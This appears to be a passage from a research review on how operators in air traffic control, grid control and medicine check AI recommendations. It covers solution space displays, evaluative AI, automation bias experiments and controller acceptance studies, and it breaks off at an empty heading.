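The solution space diagram shows in one view which of an aircraft's possible headings and speeds would bring it too close to another aircraft. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) explain the geometry in *Solution space path planning*. The second aircraft is at the centre of a circle with a radius of 5 miles. Two lines from the first aircraft just touch the circle on either side, forming a wedge about 10 degrees wide in this example. If the first aircraft's velocity relative to the second points into the wedge, the two will come too close. Shifting the wedge by the second aircraft's velocity gives the set of forbidden velocities for the first. The display lays this shape over a ring around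 the first aircraft, where direction represents heading and distance from the centre represents speed. The ring's inner and outer edges mark the slowest and fastest the aircraft can fly.

In the example, the forbidden zone at 480 knots runs from about 4 degrees left of the present heading to 15 degrees right. A controller can see that a 10-degree right turn would fail and a 20-degree one would work. If an AI recommends a heading, the display can mark it on the same ring so that the controller can check it at a glance.

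Related displays show slightly different information. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks where along a track the conflict would occur, and the Travel Space Representation marks where a controller could safely place a single turning point for a detour. In 2024 the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a control-room display based on the same principle as the solution space diagram.

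A free heading keeps the aircraft apart if the positions are correct and both aircraft then fly straight at a steady speed. The basic diagram leaves out altitude. The calculation treats turns as instantaneous, although a real aircraft keeps moving towards the conflict while it turns. Controllers allow for such errors by adding a margin to the 5 miles. The diagram does not indicate whether to turn left or right, since both are safe. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that controllers using these displays often miss the most efficient solution.

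Some air traffic control displays mark forbidden zones, each based on another aircraft's position and velocity. Wrong data would misplace a zone and also corrupt any automated advice based on it. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, therefore studied whether these displays can help controllers diagnose faults in the advice. In principle they can, because a zone that doesn't fit the rest of the traffic suggests a bad reading. An earlier conference paper, *Ecological Interface Design* (2016), found that an addition to the display helped people detect sensor failures, especially in complex traffic.

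### Simulating and criticising the operator's own plan

"What if" simulation lets operators test a plan before they carry it out, as the operator in the Dutch overload did with his contingency studies. It can show what the plan would do under the conditions the operator enters, but it can't correct a bad forecast, and it covers only the plans that operators test.

The faster a tool calculates, the more plans an operator can try. Zou and colleagues wrote a route planner for air traffic that takes an average of 3.2 milliseconds to find a path across a Dutch sector. At that speed, a controller could move a turning point around the screen and watch the rest of the route adjust. If each simulation takes three minutes, an operator facing an overload will test only the few plans that already seem promising.

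A critiquing system also starts from the operator's plan, but looks for faults in it unprompted. An operator might enter a plan to open a coupler and learn that a line the plan relies on goes out for maintenance at four o'clock. The operator then has to check one specific objection, which usually takes much less time than checking a whole machine-generated plan. Mussi and colleagues list validating a dispatcher's own idea for rescheduling trains as a possible use of AI in railway control.

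This arrangement may suit experts better than reviewing proposals. Eight airline pilots who discussed two prototypes with Zhang's team said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also didn't want to have to question each recommendation. After a later flight-simulator experiment with pilots, Zhang suggested introducing recommendations late, as a cross-check on a decision the person has nearly reached.

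When a critiquing system raises no objection to a plan, it has found none of the faults it checks for, but the plan may have others. Operators could easily take the lack of objections as approval, which would lead to errors of omission. If the system objects too often, operators will tend to ignore it, as they do any alarm that is usually false. It is also of little use to an operator who has no plan, and even an expert may have none in an unfamiliar emergency.

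### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, tells you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster, though they weren't making a decision under time pressure.

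Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. An ordinary explanation of a recommendation would list mainly the points in its favour and give little help to a doctor who suspected a different diagnosis.

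Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that puts numbers on the evidence. The weight of a piece of evidence e for a hypothesis h is

weight = log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not h) ]

Suppose a grid operator suspects that an undeclared power plant is causing an overload. A rise in the flow near the plant is eight times as likely if the suspicion is correct as if it isn't. In base-2 logarithms, that is a weight of +3. The plant's owner insists by phone that it is idle. The owner is half as likely to say this if the suspicion is correct as if it isn't, so the weight is −1. The total is +2, so the odds that the plant is the cause are four times what they were. Adding the weights assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the true cause.

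The weights come from the system's own model, so they aren't a check by themselves. The operator can check the individual items by looking at the flow reading or calling the plant again. The method also can't weigh a cause that isn't on the list, and filtering the list, as in the skin example, may remove the right answer.

Experiments have produced conflicting results. Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against hypotheses than when given recommendations. They also relied less on the AI, though they were slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think in much the same way as people using conventional AI advice. Miller had already asked why people who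 ignore explanations would pay attention to evidence. Showing evidence instead of a recommendation also demands more mental effort from users, and Miller recommends it for consequential, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore. It therefore suits a grid operator planning tomorrow's switching better than one with ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line.

One of the studies Miller cites arguably gives more support to critiquing than to offering a menu of options. Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

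### Explanations and evidence

An explanation of how a system reached its answer is different from evidence that the answer is right. Zou and colleagues' route planner can supply both. It keeps a search tree, a record of the partial routes it considered, that lets an engineer trace its choice. A controller could follow every step of that record and still not know whether the route is safe, because even a correct search will produce a wrong route if it starts from a wrong position. Drawing the route over the forbidden zones shows whether it breaks the separation rule. If the zones come from radar data that the planner didn't use, the comparison also tests the planner's data. Zou and colleagues call the planner interpretable because people can inspect its workings, but say they haven't tested whether controllers understand it better.

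Explanations of an AI's reasoning may help people least in hard cases, where they most need help. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 people used AI advice to guess professions from short biographies. In easy cases, explanations of how the text had led to the AI's answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The benefit faded as the cases became harder, and in the hardest ones the explanations tended to make people accept more wrong answers. People need some idea of the answer to notice that an explanation is odd. The participants were members of the public doing a simple task, so experienced operators might notice oddities in cases too hard for a novice.

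Explanations are more useful to people who judge a system over many decisions. Mussi and colleagues point out that operators may not need to understand an algorithm if its actions are safe, but technical staff and policymakers may need to know how its settings affect performance. After an accident, investigators may also need to reconstruct what it did. If engineers learn that an optimiser handles a certain kind of substation badly, they can warn operators to expect errors there. The warning improves an operator's estimate of p, the chance that a recommendation is right, but it doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right.

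Systems that help check a decision also have limits. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation comes with the answer. Air traffic separation and power flows are unusual because they have clear rules and well-understood physics. An emergency dispatcher who sees an alert for a possible cardiac arrest can't check it with a calculation, and can only ask the caller more questions.

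### When a proposal is the better tool

Systems that help check a decision improve only the plans people think of, which are rather few. According to NESO, grid companies have long relied on one or occasionally two switching actions prepared in advance. NESO estimates that considering combinations of two or three could save a further 1–3%, which it puts at £75 million a year for Britain. The £75 million is the top of that range, at about 3% of the £2.5 billion spent on balancing the grid in 2023/24. A commercial tool in North America has reportedly saved $100 million in congestion costs. University studies suggest savings of up to 50%, but these involve too many simultaneous switching actions for a control room to execute in practice.

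Even with a very fast simulator, operators could hardly find many of these combinations by trial and error, but they could test one that a machine had found. Grid companies also told NESO that, contrary to assumptions, operators are not apprehensive about AI tools that help with their tasks. This is slight evidence against the idea that operators reject advice because of algorithm aversion, though it comes from the companies and not from the operators.

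Operators sometimes have no time to check a recommendation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an onboard collision-avoidance system that first shows pilots nearby traffic, then warns them of a possible collision, and finally instructs them to make a vertical manoeuvre. Pilots must obey the instruction, and verifying it first could take longer than the time they have left. Engineers and regulators therefore have to check the system beforehand by testing it on many possible encounters.

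Another way to manage without a check is to limit the harm a wrong decision can do. Mussi and colleagues give the example of railways, where the signalling system works independently of the people and software that reschedule trains. If a dispatcher accepts a bad recommendation, the signals still prevent trains from being sent into danger. In the basic model, this lowers C, the loss from following wrong advice, so it is reasonable to accept less reliable recommendations unchecked. Bad advice can still cause long delays, so a dispatcher may want to check it anyway.

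## Laboratory experiments on checking and automation bias

Control room records rarely show whether an operator was right to reject a recommendation. In a laboratory, researchers decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, and they can log what people look at before accepting one. Psychologists first used such experiments to test whether people notice when automation fails, and only later to measure how people check it.

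### Complacency and the first comparisons

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency, the habit of monitoring an automated system too little. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice. The share it caught was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

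After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When people had nothing to do but monitor, they caught failures very efficiently with either routine. Complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do, which fits the idea that people ration their attention. High trust explains it less well, because the routines differed in whether their reliability changed, not in how good they were.

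Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer that monitored a simulated flight and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better than those with it, who made errors of both omission and commission.

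*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a summary from the same project, attributes the omission errors to the aid, since the two groups faced exactly the same events. But people with the aid did modestly better on all the events where it worked. Whether such an aid helps or harms overall therefore depends on how often it fails. In these experiments, the researchers choose the failure rate, and they need failures to study.

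### Recording what people check

Neither experiment established whether people had looked at the evidence against the advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), a group in Berlin, recorded this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulation of a space capsule's life-support plant. They taught 56 engineering students to run the plant in a session of four and a half hours. The plant runs automatically until a fault, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor, sets off an alarm. The student then has to find the cause and order the right repair. Most readings stay hidden until the student clicks on them, so the computer can record which ones the student consulted.

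The researchers worked out in advance which readings would settle each diagnosis. The simplest faults took two readings, others took three or four, and the hardest took two readings and two test interventions in the plant.

Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The aid gave some students only the diagnosis, also listed the steps to take for others, and carried out the steps for the rest once they confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned all 42 that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one.

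While the aid was right, the students using it looked at 93.5% of the information they needed to check it. They diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while students without an aid diagnosed about 91% correctly. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it accepted that diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly. The type of aid did not significantly affect how many students made this error.

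Of the 18 students who missed the error in the diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect it, but they had spent no longer than usual on each one. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

In a second experiment with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student was asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped part of the check. The other five had opened everything the check required, but four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he couldn't give a clear reason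 for ignoring this.

Four people is a small number, and a student who has just accepted a diagnosis may reconstruct the readings from it. But the timings in the first experiment make inattention more plausible. If inattention is the right explanation, a log can show that an operator ran a contingency study but not that they took in the result. In the basic model, the share of errors that a check catches depends on the person reading the result as well as on the calculation.

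In the first experiment, students also checked slightly less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the students whose aid would carry out the repair itself skipped the most steps, usually the test interventions. They also ordered the correct repair in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the others.

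These experiments don't yield a general rate of automation bias. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with much the same simulation, in which the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%. Each person usually faced only one wrong diagnosis, and the groups were small.

### Alarms with and without a check

Alarms allow a simpler test, because researchers can change how often the alarms are right without changing the rest of the task. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, did this in four experiments with 256 people. Participants did sums to order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. When the system raised an alarm, participants could send the container back for rework or let it pass.

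The system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were bad, which gave five groups alarms with positive predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each group practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned the exact figures. A correct response earned two points towards a bonus, and a wrong one lost two.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether alarms were right. Because gains and losses were equal, their best policy was to answer every alarm if most were right and none if most were wrong. Of the 21 students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. Researchers call it the "cry-wolf effect"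 when people ignore a system that often raises false alarms. Ignoring the alarms was mostly sensible here, and it left the students more time to order supplies.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an image that always showed whether the container was bad. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. The table compares how often they responded correctly to alarms with the best score anyone could expect without checking.

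| Share of alarms that were right | Best expected score without checking | Score when students could check | Most common response when students could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | Check |
| 30% | 70% | 95% | Check |
| 50% | 50% | Between 87% and 95% | Check |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | Check |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | Answer without checking |

When participants could check the alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even where nine alarms in ten were false, nobody ignored nearly all of them. This is some of the best evidence that people neglect unreliable alerts partly because they can't check them. False alarms were as frequent as in the earlier experiment, and the main change was the opportunity to check. Because the comparison is between two experiments, participants were not randomly assigned to be able to check or not, but both experiments used students, the same plant and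 the same alarms.

The students also checked more than the points justified. An alarm that is right 10% of the time is as predictable as one that is right 90% of the time, and checking either gained 0.4 points on average. Yet the students checked almost all of the 10% alarms and answered most of the 90% alarms without checking. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were right, students completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Günzler and Manzey describe the same pattern in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*: people tolerate a little uncertainty when they obey an alarm but not when they contradict it. The basic model can account for this if people dread missing a real fault more than the points warrant.

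A third experiment, with 60 students, nearly doubled the length of the check to about 14 seconds. This changed little, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth experiment, adding a third task did affect how people responded. The amount of other work therefore seems to matter more than a few extra seconds of checking, as it did in the 1993 experiment on complacency. But 14 seconds is short, and an operator who has to run a three-minute simulation to check a recommendation might behave differently.

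### Training and accountability

In the life-support experiments, letting people see the aid fail worked better than telling them to check, which was not enough. In the experiment with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid failed at the end, two of these 44 students accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Between the start and the end, the first group checked 97.4% of the necessary information and the second group checked 92.0%.

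The early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even after that. A manager who surveyed their trust at that point might have mistakenly worried that they were complacent.

However, people who experience missed alarms can learn that a system may miss faults without learning that its diagnoses may be wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar system. During training, some experienced faults that the alarm missed, and the others were only told that this might happen. Those who had experienced the missed faults later made fewer errors of omission, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and made about as many errors of commission as the others.

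In an experiment on two-person crews by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias had the opposite effect, reducing errors of commission but not omission. The crews were also as likely as people working alone to make either error. A second person on shift is therefore not much of a safeguard if both are watching the same automated display.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, a single staged failure was enough to reduce errors from nine to two, a large improvement, and a control room could easily add such a failure to its simulator training.

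Making people accountable has had mixed effects on automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots scenarios in which they could make errors of omission or commission. Making the pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In another experiment by Skitka's group, people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

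Fear of blame is one possible reason why operators reject good advice. These results suggest that people who expect to answer for a decision sometimes check more. They don't show whether those people also reject more correct recommendations, as the blame explanation predicts when no check is available.

### Forming one's own view first

Another proposed remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. This is meant to get them to compare two opinions instead of looking for reasons to agree with the AI. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI that gradually stopped working.

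The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were medical students in their final year, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something was wrong.

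Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. One group answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those initial answers did not decline significantly. In the last three blocks, participants did worse with the AI than people did unaided.

Participants made both kinds of error in one sitting. When the AI was right 90% of the time, they scored 81%, so they must have rejected at least one in ten of its correct answers. They would have scored 90% by accepting everything. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, they accepted 42% of them. One would expect this pattern if participants couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

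Answering before seeing the AI's answer, the proposed remedy, did not help. In the last block, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

What the researchers had told the participants may explain why. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one who is right are

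(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

If the odds are six to one in the AI's favour, the doctor should defer to it. But if the AI is right only half the time, the odds are four to one in the doctor's favour. Forming a first opinion lets the doctor see that they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is wrong. To judge that, the doctor needs either more evidence about the patient or a better estimate of the AI's current reliability, and the participants had neither.

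After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Those who answered first also lost confidence in their own judgement, although they were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. They argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a failing system because they can track results across many patients. The same would apply to an operations centre, where someone away from the desk could compare the previous day's recommendations with what happened.

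The design leaves some doubt about the causes because reliability always fell in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret. The decline in reliability was unusually steep, whereas a real fault might affect only some cases and would probably be harder to notice.

### AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, which developers call abstention. This should raise the average quality of the remaining advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied whether people might also be more willing to take advice if they received less of it.

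The 455 participants, recruited online, made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each question had two good answers and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two questions picked at random from the third to the sixth. For the other group, it always gave advice. On the last two questions, everyone received the same kind of advice. The AI recommended only good answers, and nobody learned whether they had been right.

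The effect of abstention depended on how expert people considered themselves. Among the 115 who rated their financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance on the last two questions from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop too small to rule out chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

Among self-rated experts in the comparison group, acceptance of advice on questions they had first answered wrongly fell from 57% to 41% during the experiment, although the advice was always sound. In the group with abstention, acceptance stayed roughly steady. This is unusually direct evidence that people can become less willing to accept good advice even when they have seen no false alarms or mistakes.

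Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's judgement against one's own. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But in the researchers' own analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so something else must explain most of the effect. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people may have found the task easier because they had stopped disputing the AI's recommendations.

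The comparison group may have had another reason to lose interest. On two questions, its AI recommended the alternative good answer whatever the person had chosen, so people who had already chosen well received advice that couldn't improve their decision. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that disagreement with the AI caused the decline, but the result may still partly reflect people tiring of unnecessary advice. That would be relevant to a control room where an optimiser proposes a slightly different schedule every evening.

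Abstention also creates a risk that this experiment couldn't measure. Operators who get used to an AI withholding doubtful advice may reasonably treat the advice it does give as safer and check it less. If the AI is confident but wrong, they could then make the same errors of commission as before.

### From students to operators

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review finds automation bias in experts as well as novices. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule 33% to 48% of incorrect computer advice.

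Experiments on doctors are an imperfect guide to control rooms, though. A grid operator can use a simulator to calculate what a switching action would do, but a doctor classifying a heartbeat recording has no similar way to test the answer. The heart-sound experiment is closer to emergency dispatch, although a dispatcher can question the caller and Schlicker's participants could only replay the recording.

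The experiments were also short. The Berlin students saw their first wrong diagnosis within hours, after at most 20 correct ones. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces these effects develop over months and years. Longer exposure might make operators more complacent, but it would also let them learn where a system tends to fail, which is hard to learn from a single failure.

The low stakes may be an even greater limitation when explaining why operators reject recommendations. The students in the alarm experiments could lose part of a bonus of at most €15, and no one would hold them responsible for an accident. They had also just learned the task, so they had few established methods that a recommendation could conflict with. These experiments can show that the chance to check changes how people respond to unreliable alarms, but not how much it matters compared with blame or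 professional habit.

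## Simulator studies in aviation and process control

Simulator experiments test trained operators, or people about to become operators, on displays similar to their normal ones. Unlike the students in most laboratory experiments, these participants have professional habits and can compare advice with what they would normally do. The researchers still choose the advice, so they usually know whether it was good.

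### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment from the MUFASA project that tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers imitated one by replaying the controllers' own earlier decisions. The sixteen participants, from the Shannon centre in Ireland, had an average of 2.5 years' experience. Twelve were en-route controllers, three were finishing their en-route training, and one worked in a control tower.

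In the first week, the air traffic controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained one planned conflict, in which two aircraft would pass too close unless someone intervened. The researchers rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the waypoints so that nobody would recognise a repeated scenario. In the fourth week, the controllers faced the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but safe solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and after rejecting one they could solve the conflict their own way. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

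Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports that they rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), while Westin's thesis reports 64 (25%).

The controllers are unlikely to have rejected the advice because they couldn't check it. Their display, like a solution space diagram, marked safe and unsafe headings around the aircraft and plotted the advice among them. The researchers had also told them that every advisory would resolve the conflict. In the basic model's terms, p was close to 1 and V was close to zero, yet controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues'. Being able to check sound advice therefore doesn't guarantee that operators will accept it.

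Being unable to check advice may still cause some rejections. Every controller in MUFASA had the display, so the experiment didn't measure how much more advice they would have rejected without it. The display also showed only whether a heading was safe, not whether it was better than the controller's own plan. The researchers had warned controllers that the advice might not be the best available and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. If advice is certain to work, the benefit of accepting it is B, the gain over the operator's own plan, which is very small when that plan is already good.

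Traffic levels affected acceptance about as much as the origin of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. This may be because a ready-made solution saves more effort when there is more to do. Westin suggests instead that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. All the advice was safe, so we can't tell from the acceptance rates which explanation is right.

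Controllers accepted their own solutions 18 percentage points more often than their colleagues'. This is good evidence that operators reject advice because they prefer a different method, since both kinds of advice were safe, appeared on the same display and supposedly came from the same machine. Controllers also responded faster to their own solutions, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

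### Inconsistency, transparency and bias against machines

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers to test three possible reasons why controllers reject their own solutions when a machine recommends them. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, the display may not make the advice clear enough, or controllers may be biased against machines.

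In the consistency test, all 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times. Eleven made the same basic choice at least three times. Seven of them steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, and four steered it in front. But only three controllers turned the same aircraft to the right at least three times. A replay copies a particular manoeuvre, so it could differ from what a controller wanted that day even if their general strategy had not changed.

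Some of the rejections in MUFASA probably had a cause other than controllers' inconsistency, such as the encouragement to look for something better. Controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues', which the researchers had picked for being different. If controllers rejected only advice that differed from their preference at that moment, and were equally likely to reject such advice whether it was originally theirs or a colleague's, then their own solutions must have differed from that preference more than half as often as their colleagues' did. That much inconsistency is conceivable for exact manoeuvres but unlikely for basic strategies.

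Nine trainees who had just begun on-the-job training tested two versions of the display. One showed safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed them across the aircraft's whole speed range, which made it easier to see which other aircraft was causing each conflict. The trainees said they understood the advice better with the second display, but the choice of display made no difference to how much advice they accepted. Overall, they accepted 26 of 36 advisories. Both displays showed whether the advised heading was safe, so the study tested the effect of extra detail, not the effect of being able to check the advice.

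The remaining five participants were experienced controllers. The researchers told them in some runs that the advice came from an air traffic controller and in others that it came from automation. This was nearly a clean test of algorithm aversion, since only the supposed source changed. However, the controllers rejected only one of 20 advisories, too few to show a difference between the sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposed human's solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, so a very high acceptance rate can hide disagreement.

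### Matching advice to the controller

MAHALO, a later and larger project, varied the conformance and transparency of the advice. Conformance is how closely a recommendation matches what the operator would have chosen, and transparency is how much the system shows of what it is trying to do and why. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 air traffic controllers and discarded faulty data from two. The remaining controllers were 18 in Italy, with an average of about 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of about 17.

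The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they supervised a simulated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a new heading for one aircraft whenever it detected a conflict. The recommendations had three levels of conformance. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, and group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of how controllers usually resolved conflicts.

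The advice was less personalised than planned because the researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller. Instead, they derived it from patterns in each person's six solutions to a conflict. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance they left between the aircraft across the six solutions.

Transparency also had three levels. At the lowest, the screen showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a solution space diagram, and the highest added a written explanation that included the target distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios, A and B.

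Controllers could accept the heading as given, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish trial had a reject button, which also let controllers move the other aircraft. Italian controllers could not move the other aircraft, even if they thought the system had picked the wrong one. The Italian results therefore measure how much controllers changed the advice and can't be compared with the rejection rates in MUFASA.

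Conformance had inconsistent effects, as controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advice show.

| Trial and scenario | Closest distance the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Ratings of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised advice rated above personal and group advice |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | Depended on the level of transparency |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised advice rated above group advice |
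| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group advice rated above optimised advice |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but in the first Italian scenario controllers preferred the optimised advice, which was not based on their habits. One likely reason is that the optimised advice differed considerably between the countries. In Italy it came early, involved a gentle turn of about 15 degrees and left a small gap between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and left a much larger gap. Weak personal models may also have contributed, because advice derived from six varied solutions may not have matched what the controller wanted.

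Transparency had no significant overall effect on acceptance, though acceptance tended to be lower when transparency was higher. The two higher levels added a display of safe headings, so this is further evidence that giving operators a way to check sound advice doesn't necessarily make them accept it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the simulator also had tools for verifying separation, which gave even controllers at the lowest level of transparency some way to check.

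Westin and colleagues think transparency let controllers see where they disagreed with the system. Controllers add their own margin to the required 5 miles of separation. Suppose a controller prefers to leave 9 miles. If the screen shows only a line, the controller may accept a heading that leaves 6.6 miles without noticing how small the gap will be. If the screen also shows the distance, the controller can see that the system uses a smaller margin and will adjust the heading.

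To test this, the researchers split the controllers in each trial in half by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. In the second Italian scenario, at the highest level of transparency, the median change in planned separation was 0 miles for the closer half and 2.57 miles for the rest. The corresponding medians in Sweden were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

In the first Italian scenario, when the screen showed only a line, controllers whose margins differed more from the system's agreed with it more than the others did. With the full explanation, they agreed with it less than the others, although this difference could be due to chance. This suggests that they may not have noticed how small the planned gap was when they saw only the line.

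Each half contained only nine controllers in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four scenarios allow 84 comparisons between the halves, of which about four would look significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the controllers with similar margins responded more favourably. This pattern makes the mechanism plausible, but the individual figures are less dependable.

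If the mechanism is right, lower acceptance can mean that a display is working. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help operators judge whether advice suits the situation, not persuade them to take it. Checking should raise acceptance of good recommendations only if the operator and the designer agree on what makes a recommendation good. In MAHALO, controllers and designers agreed that aircraft must stay 5 miles apart, but not on how much extra separation to add.

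### Explanations of a proposed solution

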